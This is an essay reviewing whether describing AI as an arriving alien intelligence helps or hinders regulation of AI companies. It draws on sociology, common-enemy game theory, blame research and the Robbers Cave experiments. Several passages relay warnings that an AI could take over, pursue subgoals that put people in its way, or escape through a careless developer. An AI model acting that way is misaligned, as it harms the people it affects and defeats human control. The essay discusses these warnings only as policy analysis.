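# Does framing AI as an external threat help or hinder governance of its developers?

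## What it means to describe AI as arriving aliens

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often compare it to an alien intelligence arriving on Earth. The best-known version of the comparison dates from 2014, and it was still current in October 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings" and that humanity had only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026). An external-threat frame describes AI as something that comes at humanity from outside, as an alien, an invader or an enemy. A developer frame describes the same danger as the product of named companies and states that chose to build it. Writers on AI disagree about whether the external-threat frame makes it easier or harder to put those companies under binding rules.

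Describing AI as arriving aliens could help governance, because a danger to everybody gives rivals a reason to work together. During the Cold War, Ronald Reagan made a similar remark about an alien attack. The description could also hinder governance by hiding the people who could stop building AI. Electe's newsletter essay *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* says that calling AI an agent "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide".

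The two conflicting answers both rest on the fact that the comparison sets AI against all of humanity. This puts American and Chinese officials on the same side, which is the hoped-for gain, but it also puts the chief executives of AI companies on the same side as the people their products endanger.

### Four versions of the comparison

In *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent in May 2014, Hawking, two other physicists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation sending humanity the message, "We'll arrive in a few decades." They asked whether we would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on." Later writers usually credit the image to Russell. The four complained that little serious research on the long-term risk was taking place outside a few non-profit institutes. They described AI as an arms race fuelled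 by unprecedented investment, but asked nothing of the investors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of those institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared AI to aliens to correct a mistake about its scale. In *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) told readers to picture "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds" and at first confined to computers, instead of a bookish thinker who sends ill-intentioned emails. At a million times human speed, one day holds about 2,700 years of thought. He proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with tracking of the chips and a willingness to enforce the ban by military means.

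The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The Economist in April 2023 that "we have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth." He went on to call for regulation, beginning with a rule that an AI must disclose that it is one. *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (MindBlog, 2023) reproduces the passage. That September, Harari told a London audience a story similar to Russell's but with a different ending. He said people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would arrive in five years and take control of the world, even if the aliens might be nice and cure cancer. He said this was the real situation, except that "instead of coming from outer space, [the threat is] coming from California" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*).

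Hinton has repeatedly compared AI to aliens, in varying terms. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite noticed "because they speak very good English". The notes to an episode of the podcast Keen On America, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, paraphrase him as saying that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He spoke of "alien beings" again in November 2026, to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Critics of the industry share this vocabulary with at least one insider, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who titled an essay "An Alien Mind".

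### Five claims inside the comparison

A listener can take at least five claims from the description of AI as arriving aliens: the mind is unlike ours, it comes from outside, its arrival is fixed, it is hostile, and humanity is a single side. The four authors differ in which of these claims they make.

| | Unlike ours | From outside | Arrival fixed | Hostile | Humanity one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
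| Hawking and colleagues | Only "superior" | In the image, not the argument | In the image | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | No | No, he wants it stopped | Indifferent, but deadly | Yes |
| Harari | Yes, his main point | No, "California" | Development yes, release no | Not necessarily | Mostly |
| Hinton | In part | In the image, not the argument | Yes | As a by-product of its goals | Yes |

Harari is the clearest example of an author who holds the first claim without the second. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he explained that by "alien" he meant a system that makes decisions and handles information in a fundamentally different way from humans, not one from outer space. Hinton's view of the first claim is more mixed. In his lecture "Living with Alien Beings", which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes, he argued that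 digital minds differ from ours because thousands of copies can each learn something different and then pool what they learn. But he also argued that chatbots understand language, and misremember things, much as people do.

None of the four believes that AI literally comes from elsewhere. But an alien fleet has no human builder, so a listener who remembers that image may forget that humans are creating AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) objects to the analogy because humans will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilization. Big Think published an opposing argument that AI is more dangerous than an alien starship because it will know so much about people, yet they will fear it less because humans will teach it to seem friendly. On that view, comparing AI to a starship arouses a fear that AI itself does not.

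"Fixed" can mean that the date is known or that nobody can prevent the event, and the difference matters for policy. Russell's aliens give a rough date for their arrival. In his later book, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, he expresses doubt about timing, calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and offering eighty years as a guess. Hinton regards the AI revolution as inevitable and thinks it would have come perhaps a week later without his work. Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown makes sense only if people can prevent the arrival. Harari told his London audience that nobody can just stop the development of technology, but that developing a system does not oblige anyone to deploy it.

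These texts give the least support to the claim that AI would be hostile. The Independent article called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Yudkowsky does write of a "hostile" AI, but he explains that it would neither love nor hate anyone, and that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Similarly, Hinton says in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) that today's systems mainly care about achieving "whatever goal you give them", and that the danger is that they work out subgoals for which people are in the way. The process he describes starts when a person gives the system a goal, whereas an invasion starts with the invaders' own decision to attack.

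Hinton is the most explicit about the last claim, that humanity is one side. He said in the lecture that neither the Chinese Communist Party nor Donald Trump wants AI to take over, because each wants to stay in charge. He argued that if China found out how to stop an AI from wanting control, it would therefore tell the Americans at once. But he expects no such cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or the manipulation of voters, since countries do these things to each other.

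Whether the alien comparison helps therefore depends on which of its claims is meant. The second and third claims, that AI comes from outside and that its arrival is fixed, leave out the people who build it. The fifth, that AI is a common danger, is the one that unites people. The first, that AI is a strange mind, is compatible with a strict law for whoever makes it. Harari's line about California combines a strange mind and a common danger with the place the AI comes from.

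### Problem, cause, judgement and remedy

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition of framing in 1993. Framing a subject means picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A text may supply only some of these four and leave the audience to fill in the rest.

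In Russell's message from space, the problem is the approach of something more powerful than us. The cause is the aliens' decision to travel, in which no human took part. The
story blames humanity as a whole for its complacency, and the remedy is to prepare. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) presents the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy differently, although it comes from Yudkowsky's own institute. It describes a danger as large as in any alien story, but attributes it to AI developers. It begins with the stated goal of the leading AI companies, says that research labs are building technology likely to cause human extinction, and asks governments for a rapid response.

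Electe's essay argues that people who see the danger as an alien mind reach for containment and guardians, while those who see it as a set of incentives try to change the incentives. The proposals made by people who describe AI as alien do not divide so neatly. Harari wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, with mandatory safety tests before release, and a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulators. On the day the Guardian published its interview with Hinton, he and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to record failures and set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking, which companies would have to meet. In the interview, Hinton scoffed at the idea that the industry could regulate itself and said that he was willing to be selfish and "choose humans", according to a summary posted on the Drudge Retort site (reinheitsgebot,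 2026, *AI Godfather*). So people who talk of aliens do ask for rules on developers, but their intentions do not determine whether listeners notice the rules or only the aliens.

### Who the developers are, and what it takes to govern them

A few organizations train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They rely on investors, chip makers and the governments that fund, buy or permit the work.

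Governance of developers means the rules, audits, liability, treaties and public pressure that constrain them. A rule might forbid a company to release a model before it has passed certain tests, and an audit lets an outsider check that it has. Liability makes the company pay when its product does harm. A treaty commits states to impose similar duties on their own firms, so that none gains by being lax. Public pressure comes from customers, employees and voters, and although it is not binding, the other measures are rarely adopted without it.

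Public fear of AI may not lead to binding duties on developers, which is the outcome that matters. A frightened public might demand a halt, but it might also demand that its own country build the most powerful AI first, or decide that nothing can be done.

### Two hypotheses, link by link

The case for the external-threat frame relies on the common-enemy effect, in which cooperation within or between groups increases when they face the same threat. The argument is a causal chain with four steps.

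1. People who hear the comparison come to see AI as a danger to everyone. They should then rate the shared danger higher than people who hear the same warning without the aliens. If they find the comparison silly and discount the warning, the chain fails at the start.
2. The shared danger makes them think of themselves as humans first, a common human identity, or at least persuades them that a rival's interests match their own. Greater trust in the rival country would count in favour. Fear that leaves this trust unchanged, or strengthens attachment to one's own nation, would count against.
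3. They cooperate when it costs them something. Money given up in an experiment is evidence, and so is a government that accepts limits on its own AI projects. Warm words alone are not.
4. The cooperation takes the form of duties on developers. A treaty that obliges states to license AI companies would count in favour. A joint statement with no obligations would not, and a joint project to build AI faster would count against.

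If the opposing case is right, people will shift blame, assigning less responsibility to humans or firms as they assign more to the AI.

1. People who hear the comparison come to see AI as an agent with aims of its own. Researchers can ask them directly whether the system intends things, and compare the answers with those of people who read about a product.
2. They then hold the developer less responsible. This is the link most open to doubt, because blame need not be a fixed sum. If ratings of the AI's responsibility go up while the company's stay where they were, nothing has shifted.
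3. People who blame the developer less also want fewer constraints on it. Support for regulation that falls along with blame would confirm this. But people can favour strict rules for nuclear plants without thinking the operators guilty of anything, and if support for AI rules depends on danger in the same way, less blame will do little damage.
4. Weaker demand leads to weaker duties. Evidence in favour would be legislators who drop a bill because AI seems beyond anyone's control, or courts that excuse a company because its system acted by itself. Courts that hold the company liable anyway would count against.

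Both hypotheses can be true at once. The same sentence about aliens might make an American voter more willing to support an agreement with China and less angry with OpenAI. The net effect on the law would then depend on the size of each change.

### How experiments measure such effects

Researchers mostly measure a change of that kind with randomized experiments. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 people to read either a warning about AI as an alien or the same warning about AI as a company's product. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their later answers that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. Suppose both groups then rate their support for a licensing law from 1 to 7, and the averages are 4.6 and 4.9. Whether 0.3 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary anyway, so researchers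 calculate the effect size d by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of individual answers. If the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for d is about 0.12 either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.32.

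## Theories of how a shared enemy affects cooperation and blame

Sociologists were writing about how an outside enemy makes people cooperate before the First World War. Psychologists later studied how people come to treat former outsiders as their own, and economists built games in which players choose whether to defend one another. Theories of blame come from separate work on how people decide which of several causes produced an event. Supporters of framing AI as an external threat can draw on the theories of cooperation, while critics can draw on the theories of blame and on a good deal of the sociologists' work.

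### War outside, peace inside

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside" (quoted in Brewer, 1999, *The Psychology of Prejudice*). Sumner thought that groups formed to fight over scarce resources, so loyalty within the group and hatred of outsiders grew together. If he was right, humanity has never united because it has never had an outsider to fight, and an alien would be one.

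The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave a more careful account two years earlier in *The Sociology of Conflict*. A group in conflict tends to centralize because it has to concentrate its forces. Conflict can also create unity where there was none, as Simmel thought it had in France through the struggle against the English and in Spain through the war against the Moors. Even bitter enemies will combine against a third party. But the less allies have in common, the less they agree on, and in the extreme case they share only the instinct of self-preservation. The Greeks, for example, split up again once the Persian danger had passed. Hinton's forecast of cooperation against an AI takeover, but not on cyberattacks, fits this pattern.

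Simmel also thought that a lasting threat unites people better than an actual fight. His example was the Achaean League, an alliance of ancient Greek cities whose enemies were all temporarily occupied elsewhere. He added that members with no authority above them easily separate unless a common danger holds them together. Sovereign states have no authority above them, and an AI that always seems a few years away is a lasting common threat.

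But danger can also break a group up. In peacetime, members who dislike each other can keep their distance, but an attack forces them to work closely together. Simmel observed that a family with hidden differences may come out of such a moment either united for a long time or destroyed for good. For the same reason, groups at war tolerate little dissent. Coser (1956) developed this point in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, arguing that groups in continual struggle with outsiders demand their members' complete loyalty and suppress quarrels among them, so a quarrel that does break out tends to end in a split or the departure of the dissenters.

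Suing an AI company or demanding that it submit to audits is a conflict within the human group. Coser thought such conflicts were useful as long as the parties share basic values, because they let a group adjust its rules and its balance of power. If people believed they were at war with an alien AI, they might give up these conflicts and treat a company's critics as weakening their own side.

Coser also described "safety valves," substitute targets that a society may offer people when it gives them no direct outlet for a grievance. People then aim to release tension rather than to change the situation. He called a conflict "realistic" if people direct it at whoever they think is frustrating them, to get a particular result, and "nonrealistic" if any suitable target would do. A campaign for a licensing law is a realistic conflict. Anger at AI as an alien mind could be a nonrealistic one,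 since people can express it without changing anything a company does. Coser's theory does not settle whether anger at AI draws anger away from its developers, which is a question for experiments on blame.

Later reviewers were less sure than Sumner that outside conflict brings people together. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that the hypothesis was "not uniformly true" and depended on other variables. Brewer objected to extending it from one group to several. Members of an existing group already trust each other, so a threat can rally them. When two groups without that trust have to rely on each other, they become more aware that they lack it, and each fears exploitation by the other. If they already fear or despise each other, Brewer argues, a common threat may lead them to look for scapegoats. This is a serious problem for the hope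 that fear of AI will unite Washington and Beijing, because most of the evidence for the rallying effect comes from within groups.

Brewer disputed Sumner's premise too. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, she and Donald Campbell found that almost all rated themselves above the others on traits such as honesty. But how highly a group thought of itself did not correlate with how much distance it kept from outsiders. People can therefore feel attached to humanity without an outside enemy to hate. Brewer argued that attachment to one's own group and hostility to outsiders do become linked when outsiders seem to threaten the group's survival, and the external-threat frame describes AI as that kind of threat.

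### Humanity as a single group

The common ingroup identity model, developed by the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, explains how former outsiders might come to trust each other. In *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues start from the finding that people sort each other into "we" and "they" and favour "we", even when the basis for the division is trivial. Redrawing the boundary to include both groups should therefore extend the favouritism to the former outsiders. One way is to remind people of a membership they already share, such as a school or a nation. Another is to give them a common goal or fate. A warning about an alien invasion does both, because it reminds listeners that they are all human and gives them a common fate.

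An early experiment for the model resembles the alien story. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, put 360 students into groups of three and then brought the groups together in pairs. Some pairs merged, with mixed seating and a new joint name, and their members came to like the former outsiders more. But to qualify for a $10 lottery, each merged group also had to beat another group of six that was supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus. Because the researchers varied all these features together, the results can't separate the effect of the shared name from that of the shared opponent.

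Humanity may be too large a group for people to identify with strongly. Brewer argues that people want both to belong and to be distinctive, and that very large groups satisfy only the wish to belong. An alien enemy would partly remove this difficulty by giving humans something to be distinct from. Gaertner and Dovidio address this difficulty with a dual identity, in which people still identify with their original group but also see it as part of a larger one. An official could then accept a treaty both as an American and as a human being.

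A harder problem for governance is that, if the model is right, people who adopt a common human identity will feel more warmly towards the chief executives of AI companies as well as towards foreigners. *Included but invisible?* (Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, 2016), written by the researchers who proposed the model, discusses a similar drawback in other settings, where stressing what groups have in common can hold back efforts to correct inequalities between them. *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action* (Greenaway, Quinn and Louis, 2011) found both effects named in its title in an experiment with 109 people from groups that had suffered historical atrocities. *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action* (Uluğ, Acar and colleagues, 2026) found neither effect in three experiments with Alevis, a religious minority found mainly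 in Turkey. In at least the first of these experiments, the appeal did not make participants feel a stronger human identity. The evidence that common humanity makes people lenient is therefore thin, and it concerns victims of past crimes, who may not respond as a technology company's customers would.

### Games against a common enemy

In economic models, a common enemy can produce cooperation without changing how people feel. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common‐Enemy Effects*, reviewed the work that uses non-cooperative game theory and sorted it into four strands. In this kind of game theory, each player pursues its own goals and no outside authority enforces promises. The enemy may be nature, an individual or a group.

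One theory is that an enemy makes each player's effort more critical. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, compared a natural threat with an intelligent enemy. In an invented example, two villages can each build a wall at a cost of 3. Against a flood, each wall is worth 2 to each village. If both build, each gains 4 − 3 = 1, but a village that leaves the work to its neighbour gains 2, so neither builds. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Raiders, however, attack wherever there is no wall, so one wall alone is worthless, while two together are worth 4 to each village. If both build, each again gains 1, but a village that leaves the work to its neighbour now gains 0. Cooperation is therefore possible but not certain, because building is worthwhile only for a village that expects its neighbour to build. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters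 who can catch a stag only together.

De Jaegher and Hoyer concluded that a well-meaning government might not want to tell the public that a threat is natural. This is about the strongest support the theory offers for describing AI as an enemy. Their later paper, *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (2016), is more guarded. An intelligent attacker changes the game only if the defenders move first, the attacker can see what they do, and it cannot commit itself to striking at random. Whether it then makes joint defence more likely depends on the model's parameters. An AI that could escape through the least careful company would resemble such an attacker, provided that the companies had set up visible safeguards before it tried.

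Another strand in De Jaegher's review consists of the many laboratory experiments economists have run on how people behave when their group faces another group. A third treats the common enemy as an opponent in a contest, against whom the other players form a coalition. *The Robustness of ‘Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend’ Alliances* (Rietzke and Roberson, 2013) shows that two players who fight the same opponent on separate fronts, and who share no interests, can both gain if one gives the other resources before the fighting starts. The remaining strand formalizes the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In some of these models, a player's concern for others extends to the enemies of its enemies. In others, players help those who have treated third parties in the right way.

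In *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023) found that when links take substantial resources to form, an enemy who can cut them may lead self-interested players to build an efficient network that would otherwise be unstable.

### Two games between AI labs

In the models above, the players defend against an enemy they did not create. AI labs are in a different position if the danger comes from what they build. Two small games show how much this difference matters, using illustrative numbers and payoffs averaged over possible outcomes.

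In the builders' game, two labs decide whether to race to build a powerful AI. Each lab that races gains 4 but adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 10. If only lab A races, the chance of disaster is 30 percent and each lab's expected loss is 3, so A's expected payoff is 4 − 3 = 1 and B's is −3. If both race, the chance is 60 percent and each lab's expected payoff is 4 − 6 = −2. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell, and the two right-hand columns show the same game when each lab loses 20 in a disaster.

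| Builders' game | B holds back (loss 10) | B races (loss 10) | B holds back (loss 20) | B races (loss 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −6 | −8, −8 |

With a loss of 10, racing leaves a lab 1 better off whatever the other lab does. Both therefore race and each gets −2, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. With a loss of 20, racing leaves a lab 2 worse off, so both hold back. In general, racing changes a lab's own payoff by 4 − 0.3L, where L is the size of the loss, so a lab does better by holding back when L exceeds about 13.3.

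In the arrival game, the danger comes from outside. If neither lab builds, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Each lab that builds gains 4, as before, but its AI also helps with defence, which cuts the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points.

| Arrival game | B does not build (loss 10) | B builds (loss 10) | B does not build (loss 20) | B builds (loss 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not build | −6, −6 | −4, 0 | −12, −12 | −8, −4 |
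| A builds | 0, −4 | 2, 2 | −4, −8 | 0, 0 |

In this game, building raises a lab's payoff by 4 + 0.2L, which is 6 when the loss L is 10 and 8 when it is 20. The increase in fear that stopped the labs from building in the builders' game therefore gives them a stronger reason to build in this one.

Restraint and more building both count as common-enemy effects. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) describes cooperation in which each player acts in its own interest and happens to benefit the others. A lab that holds back in the builders' game when the loss is 20 spares the other lab an expected loss of 6, and a lab that builds in the arrival game spares the other an expected loss of 4. So a legislator who learned that a common threat increases cooperation would still not know whether the threat leads to restraint or to more building.

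The games also differ in what a rule would achieve. In the builders' game with a loss of 10, any fine over 1 would make holding back the better choice and raise each lab's payoff from −2 to 0. Liability would also work, because if a racing lab had to pay for the expected loss of 3 that it imposes on the other, its gain of 1 would become a loss of 2. In the arrival game, a fine would have to exceed 6 to stop the labs, and it would lower each lab's payoff from 2 to −6. Someone who thinks the arrival game is accurate therefore has good reason to oppose rules that slow developers down.

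A lab's choice depends on the loss the lab itself expects. If the public expects a loss of 20 and labs expect a loss of 10, the public's fear alone will not stop the labs, but the public can vote for a fine.

These results depend on the games' assumptions. If one racing lab were enough to raise the chance of disaster to 60 percent, the builders' game with a loss of 20 would become a stag hunt. Each lab would hold back if it expected the other to, but would race if it expected the other to race, because its own restraint would no longer lower the risk. A belief that AI is inevitable could then cause the race. In the arrival game, if building did nothing for defence, it would gain a lab 4 however large the loss, so fear would make no difference.

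People who compare AI to aliens may be describing different games. Russell describes an arrival. Yudkowsky also uses the language of arrival, but his call for a halt to training runs belongs to the builders' game. Listeners who remember only the alien comparison would draw the opposite conclusion from the one he intended.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people discount one possible cause of an event when they can see another. This is often good reasoning. Suppose that a tenth of cars have faulty brakes, that a tenth have drunk drivers, independently of the state of their brakes, and that a car crashes only if it has at least one of these problems, and always if it does. Nineteen percent of cars then crash, and 53 percent of those have faulty brakes (10/19). An investigator who learns that the driver was drunk should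 lower that estimate to 10 percent, because drunkenness is enough to explain the crash and the brakes are no more likely to be faulty than any other car's.

Unlike the brake maker, an AI company made the thing that did the harm, so the company's decisions help cause the AI's behaviour. Learning that a guard dog bit a visitor does not make it less likely that the owner trained it to bite. Discounting one cause in light of another could still be reasonable for narrower questions, such as whether an accident came from careless testing or from behaviour that no test would have caught. The external-threat frame may encourage people to discount more than that, because a listener who pictures the AI as coming from elsewhere overlooks its connection to the company and may treat the two as rival explanations.

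The contrary view is that blame is not a fixed sum. A person's responsibility depends on what she did, what she knew and how her action led to the outcome, and a second culprit changes none of this. If two people push a car off a cliff, neither is less responsible because the other pushed too. Researchers can accidentally make blame look like a fixed sum by asking people to divide 100 points of it among an AI, its user and its developer, because every point given to the AI is then unavailable for the other two. Rating each on a separate scale allows all three ratings to rise together.

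People might also blame a company less if they believe it made no difference. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, begins with Robert McDonald, who tied for a city council seat in Kentucky at 669 votes each. His wife had called shortly before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her missing vote became news only because it would have decided the election. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies a related factor, how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. If people blame replaceable actors less, the claim that AI's arrival is fixed would excuse every developer, since another would always have built it. Hinton has said something like this about himself, estimating that AI would have come a week later without him. This excuse doesn't require anyone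 to think of AI as an agent, so a warning that treats AI as an ordinary but inevitable product could have the same effect.

### Predictions about support for rules on developers

The theories disagree about how framing AI as an external threat affects support for rules, and several predict that it will raise support for one kind of rule and lower it for another.

| Theory | Predicted effect of the external-threat frame |
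|---|---|
| Sumner and Simmel | More support for strong central control, including control of companies, as in wartime |
| Coser | Less support for lawsuits, audits and public criticism, because they divide the group or because anger has gone to the AI |
| Common ingroup identity | More support for treaties with rival states, and more leniency towards executives |
| Brewer, on groups that distrust each other | More blame for the rival country, and rules for its developers before one's own |
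| Stag hunt | More support for rules if people expect rivals to accept them too, and little change otherwise |
| Builders' game | More support as the perceived danger grows |
| Arrival game | Less support for limits on building as the perceived danger grows |
| Discounting | Less support, if people see the AI and its developer as rival causes and want rules only for the blameworthy |
| Blame without a fixed sum | No loss of support through blame, so support depends on how dangerous AI seems |

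Researchers cannot distinguish most of these theories by asking only whether the government should "regulate AI" in a survey, because someone who wants the army to take over the AI companies and someone who wants victims to be able to sue them would both answer yes. Separate questions about licensing, liability and treaties would help, as would asking whether respondents think the danger would remain if the companies stopped.

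## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared threat

Experimenters can directly test whether people who share a threat will give something up for each other. They form groups, threaten them and measure what the members contribute. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif did this with boys at summer camps, and later researchers have mostly used games played for small sums at university computers. The threats came from other people or bad luck, not from robots or AI, so the experiments test the common-enemy effect in general rather than the alien comparison.

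### Robbers Cave

Sherif wanted to find out how hostile groups could make peace, so he first had to create hostility between two groups. In 1954 his team took two groups of about ten boys, aged 11 and 12, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The boys were strangers from settled middle-class families, and they thought it was an ordinary summer camp. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, at first lived apart and developed their own leaders and customs. The staff then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys burned each other's flags, and when the staff brought them together for meals and films, the meals turned into food fights.

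The staff next gave both groups a problem that seemed to need everybody's help. They secretly shut the valve on the camp's water tank, put two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. Thirsty boys from both groups searched the pipeline, met at the tank and worked on the tap with their knives for about 45 minutes. When the water ran, the Rattlers let the Eagles, who had brought no canteens, drink first, but the two groups threw food at each other again at supper that evening.

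The two groups of boys became friendlier only after a series of shared problems. They pooled their money to hire a film, and later they pulled a truck that the staff pretended would not start. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that boys in one group chose almost no friends from the other during the conflict, but 23 percent of the friends they chose afterwards were from that group. In the other group the figure reached 36 percent. The harshest ratings of the opponents, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of all ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

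Sherif had also tested a common enemy, as opposed to a common threat such as thirst, at his first camp, in Connecticut in 1949. The two groups there joined forces against a softball team from outside. He called the method effective but dropped it because he thought that uniting some groups against others led to larger conflicts in the long run. According to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the peace was only temporary, and the boys now had a new conflict with the outside team. Sherif's objection has less force if the enemy is an AI, since a wider conflict with an AI need not set more people against each other. But the peace at the camp faded within a summer, which makes it a poor model for a treaty that has to last for decades.

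The Robbers Cave staff, who had caused the water shortage themselves, also told the boys that vandals had tinkered with the system in the past, so that the boys would not blame the camp. The boys ended up asking one of the staff to help them with the tap. Critics of the external-threat frame fear a similar pattern, in which people who cause a problem point to outsiders and are then asked to help fix it. However, Sherif never ran a version in which the boys knew who had shut the valve, so we can't tell whether the vandal story affected blame or cooperation.

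Later research on the camps showed that the staff did much to create the hostility. Drawing on the archives and on interviews with former campers and staff, Perry (2014) found in *The view from the boys* that the staff supplied the matches for burning flags and inflated scores to increase the rivalry. Sherif's colleague O. J. Harvey told her that the staff let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared that homesick boys would leave if they lost. At the second camp, in New York State in 1953, the boys were too friendly for the experiment, and some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. One staff member told Perry that the study was supposed to be like watching a rat in a maze, without pushing the rat.

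Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the experimenters were a third group in the camps. The boys in the 1953 camp noticed this. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and one boy found a notebook of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the adults wanted them to fight. Sherif called the camp off. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can turn against whoever is setting them against each other, if they can see who it is.

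Perry's findings weaken Sherif's account of how conflict starts more than his account of how it ends. The boys might have made peace simply because the adults stopped encouraging them to fight, and Perry describes the final phase as a relief to both boys and staff. But the shared meals turned into food fights after the tournament had ended, so its end alone did not reconcile the boys.

Strangers may also react differently from people with a history. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend Sherif's work but accept that the staff faked a raid in 1953. They argue that the boys that year stayed friendly because they had made friends before the staff divided them. Friendship cannot be the whole explanation, since the boys of 1949 had also made friends first and still came into conflict. Tyerman and Spencer (1983), in *A Critical Test*, studied scouts who already knew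 each other well. Sherif's theory predicted that solidarity within each group would rise during their camps, but it fell. AI companies and governments have long histories with each other, so they may resemble the scouts more than the boys at Robbers Cave.

### Games between teams

Economists and psychologists later replaced camps with games in which they could change one feature at a time. In 1994 Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef published a comparison that many others have built on. Dengler and Mahl describe the rules in *Experimentvorstellung*. Six students play in two groups of three. Each student receives 5 Israeli shekels and either keeps them or gives them up for the group. Everyone also gets a bonus of 9 shekels, plus 3 for each giver in their own group and minus 3 for each giver in the other group.

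Within each group this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a member who gives 5 shekels gets back only 3, while the three members together get 9. The researchers compared this with a game for a single group of three, in which giving had the same costs and benefits within the group but did not affect anyone else. A player who cared only about money would keep the 5 shekels in both games.

The students gave 54.7 percent of the time when they faced a rival group and 27.2 percent of the time when they did not. The rivalry doubled cooperation without changing what a player gained by cooperating. The sample was small, with 90 male students in fifteen sets of six, only five of which played against a rival. But *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) reports that several later studies replicated the result, although in some it depended on the players' personalities. *The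 Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) describes a similar increase outside the laboratory.

In this game, though, the extra cooperation was wasted. If nobody gives, every player finishes with 14 shekels. If all six give, the gifts cancel out and every player finishes with 9. A shared enemy made the students more generous to their teammates but left them poorer as a whole. Similarly, two countries could each rally behind their own AI companies and both end up in more danger. Citing such experiments in favour of the external-threat frame means assuming that all of humanity will act as one team. If people hear a warning about AI as a warning about another country's AI, the same experiments give reason to expect a more determined race.

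The students may not have wanted to hurt the other side. *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation* describes a game in which players could contribute to two funds. Both helped the player's own group equally, but one also harmed the rival group. Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless fund. So people in a conflict between groups will often protect their own side without harming the other if they are given a way to do it. Safety research that one country shares with another might be an example.

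The effect also wore off. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (1996) compared the same two kinds of game over 40 rounds. Players facing a rival group cooperated more at first, but their cooperation declined until the difference between the games disappeared. Governing AI developers takes years of inspections and funding renewals, so it resembles the later rounds more than the first.

### A threat to the group or to oneself

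Ori Weisel and Ro'i Zultan, who wrote the 2021 review, suspected that a threat brings people together only if they see it as aimed at their group. They tested this by describing the same payoffs in two ways. One set of instructions compared the two groups' total contributions, so that the groups appeared to be competing for a shared resource. In the other, each player learned that her own earnings would rise with every contribution from her group and fall with every one from the other group, which presented the rivals as a threat to her as an individual.

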